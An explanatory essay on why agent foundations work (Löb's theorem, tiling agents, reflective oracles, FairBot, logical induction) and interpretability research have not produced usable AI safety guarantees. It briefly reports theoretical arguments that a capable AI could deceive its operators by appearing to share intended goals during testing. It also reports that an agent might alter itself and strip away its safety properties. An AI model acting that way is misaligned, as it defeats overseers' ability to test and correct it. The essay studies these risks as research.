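# Why early agent foundations and interpretability research did not yield usable safety guarantees

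## What the two programmes hoped to guarantee

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems that may come to exceed human abilities. Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them on many questions or tasks, and release them if the results seem good enough. Researchers in two programmes, agent foundations and interpretability, hoped for stronger assurance than testing provides. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what ideal reasoning, decision-making and goal-directedness are. From 2013 it was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Interpretability research explains the behaviour of trained systems, often from their internal workings. Teams at universities, nonprofits and the large AI companies now work on it.

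Both programmes have produced results, and some researchers still pursue the original aims of each, but neither has yet produced an assurance that could replace testing the systems companies sell.

### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee has three parts: a claim that a system will behave in a stated way over a stated range of situations, the assumptions the claim depends on, and a check that a doubter could use to confirm it. In the easy case of a sorting program, the claim is that for any list of numbers, the program returns the same numbers in ascending order. The assumptions are that the processor carries out its instructions correctly and that the list fits in memory. The check is a proof that covers every list without testing each one, and a second, simpler program can verify that proof line by line.

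A sound guarantee is usable only if it covers a system that people really build, concerns a property that matters for safety, and is affordable. A theorem about a reasoner with unlimited computing power does not cover any machine that could be built. A proof that an image classifier gives the same answer when the picture gets slightly brighter may cover a real system but have almost no bearing on harm. A proof about a large model may be possible in principle but cost more than building the model.

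Properties that matter also tend to be hard to define precisely. Unlike "ascending order", "does not deceive its users" has no exact definition that a mathematician could start from. Part of the work in both programmes went into trying to find one or work without one.

### Weights, activations and gradient descent

The sorting program is easy partly because a person wrote it, with a reason for every line. Modern AI systems are made differently. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. An image or a sentence is first converted to numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, sums the products, adds constants, and applies a simple function to the results, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list *x* into *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is the table of weights, *b* the list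 of constants and *f* the simple function. The layer's outputs are called its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

Training, not a programmer, sets a network's weights. The weights start out random, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a batch of examples. Calculus then gives how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with fresh examples a very large number of times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design this training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

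So a developer can store every weight and record every activation and still have no description of what the network does with them. Because there is no programmer's reasoning for a proof to follow, the developer can only run the network and observe what it does.

### Why passing tests falls short

Testing does give a guarantee of a kind, and its strength is easy to work out. Suppose a system fails on some unknown share *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* independent tests turn up no failure at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

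(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, a thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If a person needs a minute to judge each output, that comes to 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Even at one in a million, a system that handles a billion requests could still fail about a thousand times. That may be tolerable for an ordinary product, but not when a failure can't be undone.

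The cost of testing is the smaller problem, because automated grading can reduce it. The bound also assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the same mix of situations the system will meet in use, and that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. If either assumption is false, the bound no longer holds, and three million tests without a failure may imply nothing about how the system will behave in use. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Testing such a model on more photographs of fishermen would only have added to its correct answers without exposing the flaw.

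In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein cited an experiment in which a search algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, so tests on such a simulation would not have revealed it. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter systems to find stranger shortcuts, and concluded that testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working is "insufficient". *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, more mildly calls extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient".

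A system might also behave differently because it is being tested. Soares and Fallenstein argued that most goals would give a very capable agent a reason to deceive its operators. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argued that training, as a search through a rich enough space of programs, can turn up a program that itself pursues a goal. Even if its goal differs from the intended one, the program has a reason to appear to share the intended one. These arguments were theoretical and not based on measurements of trained systems. If they are right about even some systems, passing tests is weakest as evidence where the stakes are highest, because a system hiding its goal would pass the same tests as one that has the intended goal.

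### Agent foundations: the theory first

MIRI's remedy was to work out the theory before anyone built the dangerous system. By its own later account, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, then turned to more engineering-heavy projects in 2017 and later to policy. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the plan, with six supporting papers on its main problem areas. The agenda was named "Agent Foundations" only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second one MIRI was starting in parallel.

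Soares and Fallenstein wrote that confidence in a system requires a formal understanding of why it will behave well. They split this into knowing precisely what problem the system should solve and knowing why that particular practical system can be expected to solve it. The second part had to wait until a practical system existed, but they thought they could study the first straight away.

Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe, writing about a supposed chess-playing automaton, argued that no machine could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that works through the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can build the full tree, but Shannon's description lets a programmer state what a practical shortcut approximates and gives some grounds for trusting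 it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for intelligence in general, an ideal that nobody would ever run but that people could use to judge real systems.

This falls some way short of a guarantee in the sense of the sorting program, as Soares and Fallenstein openly acknowledged. They called program verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of code, "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software, but left it out of the agenda mainly because plenty of other people were already working on it. Their central claim was that in safety-critical applications "it is crucial that the theory come first". The revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), made the slightly weaker claim that "certain theoretical insights" must come first. They still suggested that an agent might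 need something akin to formal verification before taking a step as risky as modifying itself.

Demski and Garrabrant later redrew the map of open problems around a single difficulty. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game: he stands outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and acts on it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, consists of the same stuff, and can alter her own parts or have others alter them. The standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei, and any AI system that runs on real hardware is in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant divide her predicament into four problems:

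- Decision theory is the problem of what it means to choose the best action when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the world and only one of the options will ever happen.
- Embedded world-models is the problem of reasoning well about a world too big to fit inside the reasoner.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor more intelligent than oneself that will still serve one's goals.
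- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's internal parts from working towards goals of their own.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these are four views of one problem and cannot be cleanly separated. The four bear fairly directly on guarantees, and embedded world-models is perhaps the clearest case. Many theorems about learning assume that the true world is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and that assumption is false for an agent smaller than its world.

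MIRI's staff denied that all this was a plan to prove that an AI is safe, though readers have often taken it as one. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI, 2016), one staff member wrote that the staff did not generally think in terms of "proving the friendliness" of a system. According to the same answer, one could probably prove some statistical facts about a realistic system, such as that a component's error rate vanishes under certain assumptions, but it was not yet clear how useful such proofs would be. The harder task was to find out which properties a safe system should have and what assumptions about the world those properties rely on. In the same session, Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that MIRI was not looking for "proven" solutions, which seemed unrealistic.

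Of the three parts of a guarantee, MIRI aimed to specify the property and the assumptions, and expected the check to be statistical at best. It is therefore fair to judge the programme on whether it described exactly what to aim for, in a form that the builders of real systems could use, but not on its failure to deliver a safety proof.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, also set a short-term test for the programme. In 2015 he named five large open problems, including how to reason well about unproven mathematical claims and about the behaviour of smarter reasoners, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He wrote in 2016 that he would have lost confidence in the approach without results of that calibre. He counted logical induction, a new way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved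 them, as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five problems. He added that it was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level". The programme was therefore doing well on its own short-term test in 2016, but Soares did not claim that the test measured safety.

Soares and Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, disagreed about how hard it would be to align a system without a principled theory of how it does its abstract reasoning. Soares named this disagreement, and it explains much of the later argument. If aligning a system without such a theory is nearly impossible, slow theoretical work is worth almost any wait, but if it is only difficult, that time might be better used developing methods for existing systems.

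### Interpretability: from single answers to whole networks

Interpretability researchers, by contrast, start with a network that already exists and ask what it has learned. Their aims have shifted more than MIRI's did. Sharkey and colleagues describe three overlapping threads of work that roughly follow one another in time. In the first, researchers built models simple enough to read, such as small decision trees, and measured how sensitive they were to their inputs and training data. As networks grew, researchers focused more on why a model had made a particular decision. They usually answered this with an attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For a photograph, this produces a heat map highlighting the pixels that counted most towards "fish". Such a map might well have exposed the fishermen's fingers, but it concerns only one decision on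 one input, and a guarantee has to cover inputs nobody has looked at.

Mechanistic interpretability, the thread most relevant to guarantees, tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned for solving a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A circuit is a group of parts and connections that seems to carry out one identifiable computation. The recovered algorithm can be very different from how a person would do the task. For example, a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

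Neurons, the single units whose activations make up a layer, proved awkward to use as the basic parts of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes how often one neuron responds to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions in the space of activations, usually spread over many neurons. This led to a more ambitious project than tracing one circuit at a time. Researchers aimed to decompose all of a network's activations into features, with tools such as sparse autoencoders, and so obtain a complete vocabulary for describing whatever the network computes.

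Published statements in the field differ on how much of a network must be explained before the work pays off. Bereska and Gavves give the aim of mechanistic interpretability as to "completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode, which is a program written out for human readers. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Work could therefore meet their definition without predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs. They offer the prospect of "greater assurance" about AI systems but do not promise a guarantee. Their review has 29 authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, and includes a notice that its views are not necessarily those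 of any one of them. Both statements date from 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence of what the field had come to want than of what its pioneers expected.

The difference between the two aims matters because safety claims are often claims that something is absent. A partial explanation of a network can be enough to find a mechanism for deception in one part of it, which is useful. To claim that the network contains no such mechanism, a researcher needs a complete specification of it or a way to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs, including those nobody has tried. Better monitoring and finer control, which Sharkey and colleagues also list as goals, could make a system much safer without justifying that claim.

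## Proofs about an agent's own successors

Soares and Fallenstein's suggestion that an agent might need something like formal verification before modifying itself had a known difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff had described it a year earlier in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that acts only when it has proved the action safe, and asked whether this agent could approve building a successor that follows the same rule. An agent's properties "tile" if each generation has reason to pass them on unchanged, like a tile repeated across a floor.

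The parent can't decide whether to trust a successor by checking its actions one by one, because a successor worth building will meet situations the parent never considered and may be better at handling them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with turning this into a requirement called the Vingean Principle, which says that the parent must be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, even though the parent cannot predict its choices.

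### What the parent has to prove

Let *T* be the theory in which the parent writes its proofs, a set of axioms and rules of inference covering arithmetic and whatever the parent knows about the world. Let *G* be its goal, for instance that the world is never destroyed. The parent takes an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*, "if *b* happens, then *G* holds". Proofs are strings of symbols, and strings can be coded as numbers, so a theory about numbers can also express facts about its own proofs. Logicians write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". This is a different claim from *P*, because it is about whether a certain string exists, even when *P* is about reactors or rainfall.

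Now suppose the successor also uses *T*. The parent knows that the successor will do *b* only if □(*b* → *G*). To conclude that *G* will hold, the parent must get from "there is a proof that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", for every *b* the successor might pick. So *T* has to prove

□(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every *b*.

Löb's theorem limits this, even though it looks harmless because the parent already relies on *T*'s proofs. The theorem, from 1955, states that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. A theory can therefore prove that its own proofs of *P* are sound only when it can prove *P* anyway.

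Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and add "*P* is false" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that □*P* is false, meaning that *T* never proves *P*. It also proves that if *T* never proves *P*, adding "*P* is false" to *T* cannot cause a contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means "*P* is false" contradicts *T*, so *T* proves *P*.

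When *P* is *b* → *G*, a theory *T* that proves its own safety proofs are correct for every action also proves that every action is safe, including those that would destroy the world. A parent that can still tell safe actions from unsafe ones therefore cannot give a blanket endorsement to the safety proofs of a successor with the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

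A successor can use a different theory, *T*′, but *T* can prove that whatever *T*′ proves is true only if *T*′ is strictly weaker than *T*. If *T* proves this, then *T* proves everything *T*′ does, because *T* can verify any proof in *T*′ and derive its conclusion. If *T*′ also proved everything *T* does, it would prove its own reliability and therefore, by Löb's theorem, every sentence, including false ones.

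A chain of three generations shows how each agent ends up able to prove less than its parent. The grandchild reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The child has PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. The parent has the child's theory plus the assumption that whatever that theory proves is true. The parent can approve the child because it accepts any proof the child might act on, including the child's justification for building the grandchild. The child can justify building the grandchild because it accepts proofs in PA. The grandchild has no assumption about PA's reliability, so it can approve only a machine with a weaker theory, not one like itself. A designer who wants a hundred generations can add a hundred such assumptions, but has to pick the number in advance.

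### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound (a theory is sound if everything it proves is true). Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, explains that these theories are consistent but prove some false statements. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that every such sequence has this problem. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then the theories' axioms can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

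In the paradox of Yudkowsky's title, an endless line of agents takes turns beside a button, and the goal is for one of them to press it at some time. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent reasons that the second will act only on a proof that the goal will be met, and that such proofs are reliable, so the button will get pressed whatever the first agent does. It therefore does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way about the next one, so nobody ever presses the button. Yet every agent has proved that the button gets pressed at some time *t*, which could be true only if *t* were one of the extra numbers.

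Some readers doubted that this matters. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objected that agents could hardly keep leaving a task to their successors forever in real life, and that it seemed unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite problems. The reply was that a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so the formalism has failed to capture some ordinary piece of human reasoning. Discounting would probably remove the paradox, since an agent that places less value on later presses has a reason not to wait. But it also makes a civilisation that flourishes for a very long time and then dies almost as good as one that never dies, and not everyone wants to build that into a goal.

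Fallenstein's note, which describes joint work with Paul Christiano, repairs the chain by asking for less. Each theory proves only that the next is consistent:

*T*ₙ = PA + (ψ(*n*) → "*T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent").

Here ψ(*n*) is the claim that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular *n*, ψ(*n*) can be checked in PA by decoding the number. For example, *T*₅ proves ψ(5) and therefore proves that *T*₆ is consistent. PA cannot prove that ψ(*n*) holds for all *n*, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, and this limit keeps Löb's theorem from making the theories inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound.

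Consistency is enough for goals of the form "never do *X*". Suppose *T*₆ proved that an action would never lead to the world's destruction. If the claim were false, the destruction would come at some definite time, and PA could prove this by calculating forward to that time. *T*₆ would then prove both the claim and its opposite, which *T*₅ proves to be impossible. The argument assumes that a finite computation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time. The argument does not help with the button, because no single moment refutes "somebody will press it eventually". The theories in the chain still lose theorems from one generation to the next, but Fallenstein shows that their strength on the scale logicians normally use stops falling after finitely many steps.

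This solves the problem as originally posed. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a later MIRI workshop, counts a consistency-based chain and another design, model polymorphism, as avoiding both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It also raises the question of why nobody was satisfied. In the chains, an agent can trust a slightly modified successor but not an exact copy, so it has to rewrite itself at each step. Model polymorphism lets an agent trust its future self, but only about future decisions, not the current one.

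In the most everyday example on the list, an agent proves a difficult theorem *P*, writes it in a notebook, and finds the entry a week later. It can infer that it once proved *P*, which gives it □*P*, but it can't derive *P* from that, so it has to do the proof again. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on □*P* as though it were *P*, which solves the notebook problem but doesn't remove the original obstacle.

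Another case on the list is more disputed. An agent sees an exact copy of itself, facing the same decision, choose action *a*. Making the same choice would save effort, but most of the designs can't justify it. One commenter thought they shouldn't be able to, because if an agent treats "I am going to do *a*" as evidence that *a* is safe, anyone who can convincingly predict its behaviour can persuade it to do anything. The list's author answered by stipulating that the copy had worked out its decision for itself.

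### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns certainty, so an agent with degrees of belief might escape it. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried this approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They addressed Tarski's 1936 theorem that no consistent language able to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Such a definition would let the language form a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the new result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

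The approach gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about those probabilities. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions, the system must be certain that it does. Take the sentence "my probability is below one half". If its probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that the sentence is true, which would make its probability 1 and contradict the assumption. If the probability were above one half, the same reasoning would make it 0. A probability of exactly one half causes no contradiction. The system is then certain that the probability lies within any given distance of one half, however small, but not whether it is below, above or exactly one half.

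So the system cannot know its own beliefs exactly, but it can know them to any desired precision. The proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist and gives no method for computing them. *Vingean Reflection* reports that this kind of self-trust is still vulnerable to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox. As far as the list's author knew, it was still an open question whether it got past the Löbian obstacle.

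*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applied the same trick to programs. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The oracle in this paper answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 more than half the time. A program could try to contradict the oracle by asking this question about itself and doing the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, with even odds. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case either answer is allowed. With such an oracle, one can define agents that treat other agents as part of their environment, whereas classical game theory has to list the players separately.

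These agents fail at the button as well. Suppose each agent presses it only if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that it will be pressed later. The oracle can consistently give every agent a probability of 1, so none of them presses. Each answer agrees with the next, and the chain never reaches an actual press that could test them. Later work has brought the oracles a little closer to real machines. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that, for some of these oracles, a program can make successive guesses at the answers that eventually stop changing, though nobody can tell when they have. It also acknowledges that the critical assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

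### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem, which blocks a parent agent from trusting its successor, can also produce cooperation between unrelated agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would do well against its twin, but as Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a single comment to the twin's code would make the first program defect.

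*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a product of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, offers a sturdier program. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When FairBot meets FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other, but the outcome is settled:

1. Let *P* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
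2. The proof that FairBot is searching for, that its opponent cooperates with it, is in this case a proof of *P*.
3. If there is such a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The theory can verify this by reading the code, so it proves □*P* → *P*.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves *P*. The proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate even if their programs are written differently. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If "*A* and *B*" has a proof, so does each half, and then both programs cooperate. The theory therefore proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), and by Löb's theorem it also proves "*A* and *B*", so both programs cooperate. No program can exploit FairBot if the theory proves only truths, because there is then no proof that a defector will cooperate.

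Löb's theorem helps here because FairBot's code makes *P* true as soon as a proof of *P* exists. FairBot needs this link between proof and truth for only one sentence, which is about its own behaviour. A parent considering a successor needs the link for every claim of the form "this action is safe", and the parent cannot make those claims true by writing a line of code.

FairBot as described could never run, because its search never ends if there is no proof to find. A real version has to defect if it finds no proof within, say, *k* characters. But □ in Löb's theorem means a proof of any length, so the derivation above no longer goes through. It isn't obvious that anything could replace it, since a program with a fixed computation limit can't simulate an opponent that uses the same amount of computation to simulate it. Critch proved a version of the theorem in which every proof has a length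 limit. Roughly, if the theory proves for every *k* that a short enough proof of *P*(*k*) would make *P*(*k*) true, and the permitted length grows fast enough with *k*, then *P*(*k*) holds for all *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots with large enough proof limits therefore cooperate, since each can find a short general argument about the other without simulating it.

The construction has had a modest influence on later work. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the FairBot derivation in an appendix. Payor found a way to get proof-based cooperation without Löb's theorem, by having a program cooperate when it can prove that its opponents would cooperate if it cooperated.

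### What a developer could do with these results

Developers of current AI systems can apply little of this work directly. AI systems now help to build their successors by writing code, producing training data and running experiments, and people decide whether to release the result, mostly on the basis of tests. The existing model does not approve its successor by proof, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. Neither model has a list of axioms that anyone could compare for strength, and nobody knows how to write "this action is safe" as a formula about the successor's weights, which gradient descent produces. FairBot has a similar problem, since it needs an opponent whose code allows a reasonably short proof of what the opponent will do.

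The work closest to the original setting comes from programming-language research. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes software that can rewrite its own interpreter, the part that determines what its programs mean. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must attach a proof that it meets a stated policy. A small trusted checker then accepts or rejects the change. In one example, the policy is that everything that worked before must keep working. The system accepts a change that gives meaning to expressions such as (2 3 4), which now multiplies out to 24, and rejects one that would double every numerical result.

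This is a guarantee about running code, but preserving old behaviour falls far short of preventing harm. It avoids Löb's theorem because the checker examines each proof as it arrives and does not have to approve in advance every proof a successor might find. The difficulty returns when the proposed change is to the checker's own rules. Amin's design allows such a change only if another checker one level up approves it. This resembles the stacked theories in the three-generation chain, and she lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among her open questions.

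One argument for research on tiling is about long chains of self-modification. If each modification carries a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an agent's goals, a billion modifications will almost certainly corrupt them, and it is hard to see what other than proof could make the risk per step low enough. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski argues instead that self-trust is the bottleneck, because an agent that doesn't trust its own future decisions has a motive to change itself, perhaps by removing the properties that made it safe. He counts people's trust in AI systems as another instance of the same question. Defenders of the research have never claimed that developers need it for today's models. The first argument depends on AI systems someday modifying themselves many times without outside checks, and the second on their being agents that weigh up their own future choices.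 If neither happens, the research loses most of its practical value but remains mathematically interesting.

The work has continued on a small scale. In 2025 Payor published *Working through a small tiling result*, in which bots decide whether to take a chocolate and whether to accept a given successor. A bot is good if every chain of accepted successors that starts with it keeps taking the chocolate. Payor summarizes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself with future decisions.

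Demski and colleagues replace proof-based agents with agents that maximise expected utility, citing Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. These agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. One version of the agent chooses a complete plan for every possible situation at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan without it produces the same outward behaviour. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in advance in a single calculation, so there is no later self for it to trust.

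The other version decides one situation at a time, as a real agent must, and its expectations about its other choices can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, for $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to pick red the other time, it picks red this time, and so can end up with $5 instead of $10. A theorem for this version has to assume that such failures don't happen, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They replace it with narrower ones, including that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its own judgement as by fixing it now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note on a personal website, covers the case where that expectation is slightly wrong.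 The error carries over to the conclusion without growing, so the agent would have to learn to predict its own later choices ever more accurately for the theorem to hold in the long run. Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches, and write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice.

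## Theorems that assume ideal reasoners

An agent that maximises expected utility, like those in the recent tiling work, needs a probability for everything that bears on its choice. That includes mathematical facts it could work out but hasn't yet, such as what another program will output. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. Its rules require that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, a probability of about 10% would be more sensible.

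### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner posts prices and has to buy or sell at them. Meanwhile a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. On day *n*, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. Traders place orders based on the price history. They have to be efficiently computable, meaning that the time a trader needs to produce its order for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

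Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day *t*, the trader has risked at most *t*/2 dollars. From then on, each 50-cent share is immediately worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows without limit. A trader "exploits" a market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount but can grow without limit, where net worth is calculated under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

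Many other properties follow from this definition. One concerns a series of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, where the digits are too far along for the reasoner to compute in time. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell a share and wait for the answer, making about 5 cents a time on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, which the theorem assumes but does not prove.

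A logical inductor can also assign high probability to claims before they are proved. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no single proof covers every input. Running the program proves the claim for any one input, but this may take centuries. The price of the claim for input *n* on day *n* still approaches $1 as *n* grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these claims for less than $1 and collecting $1 on each one later.

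Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and on day *n* use the first *n* of them.
2. Run each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, shrinking its orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
3. Combine all these versions into one large trading firm, in which trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has weight 2^−(*k*+*b*).
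4. Search for prices at which the firm's orders that day earn at most 2^−*n* dollars, however the sentences turn out.

Suitable prices exist because the definition requires orders to change continuously with prices. If the firm would buy at one price and sell at another, it does neither at some price in between. If it would buy at every price, setting the price at $1 leaves it no profit. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the firm never makes more than a dollar in total. A trader that exploited the market would bring the firm unlimited profit, so no such trader exists.

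The fourth step makes the algorithm far too slow to use. It tries every possible list of fractional prices and checks each list against every way of assigning true or false to the traded sentences. With 50 sentences, each list requires 2^50 checks, or about a million billion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that a stricter definition of an efficient trader would make the inductor faster, but it would also miss more patterns.

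### What a limit implies about a particular day

Even with faster hardware, the user would not know when to trust the prices. The theorem about π guarantees that, for any margin of error, there is some day *N* after which the price stays within that margin of 10 cents, but it puts no bound on *N*. The rule of three for testing is much weaker in other ways, but it does guarantee a stated error after a finite, known amount of work.

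Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. Every theorem that follows from the definition would still hold if the prices for the first trillion days were random numbers. Those theorems therefore can't rule out meaningless prices during any period in which a person could use the inductor.

Their algorithm has a stronger guarantee than the definition alone provides, but it is still too weak to be useful. After weighting, the firm as a whole earns less than $1, and all its other traders together can lose at most $2, so any one trader's weighted winnings stay below $3. For trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars, this caps total winnings at 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, the cap is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. If a systematic error in the prices earned this trader 10 cents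 a day, the error could last more than 10^31 days without exceeding the cap, while the universe is about 5 × 10^12 days old. The algorithm may correct the error much sooner, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

Logical induction showed that a computable reasoner could have all these properties at once. Earlier proposals had achieved only some of them, and at least one had no computable version. The speed of convergence remained open, as did the question of what a reasoner with limited time should think about, which the algorithm does not decide.

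### A list of hypotheses that includes the truth

Theorems about learning from observation often do give finite-time bounds, but they rely on a different assumption. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, illustrates this assumption clearly. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world and gives an *L*-bit program a starting weight of about 2^−*L*. As observations arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the programs that predicted them well. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

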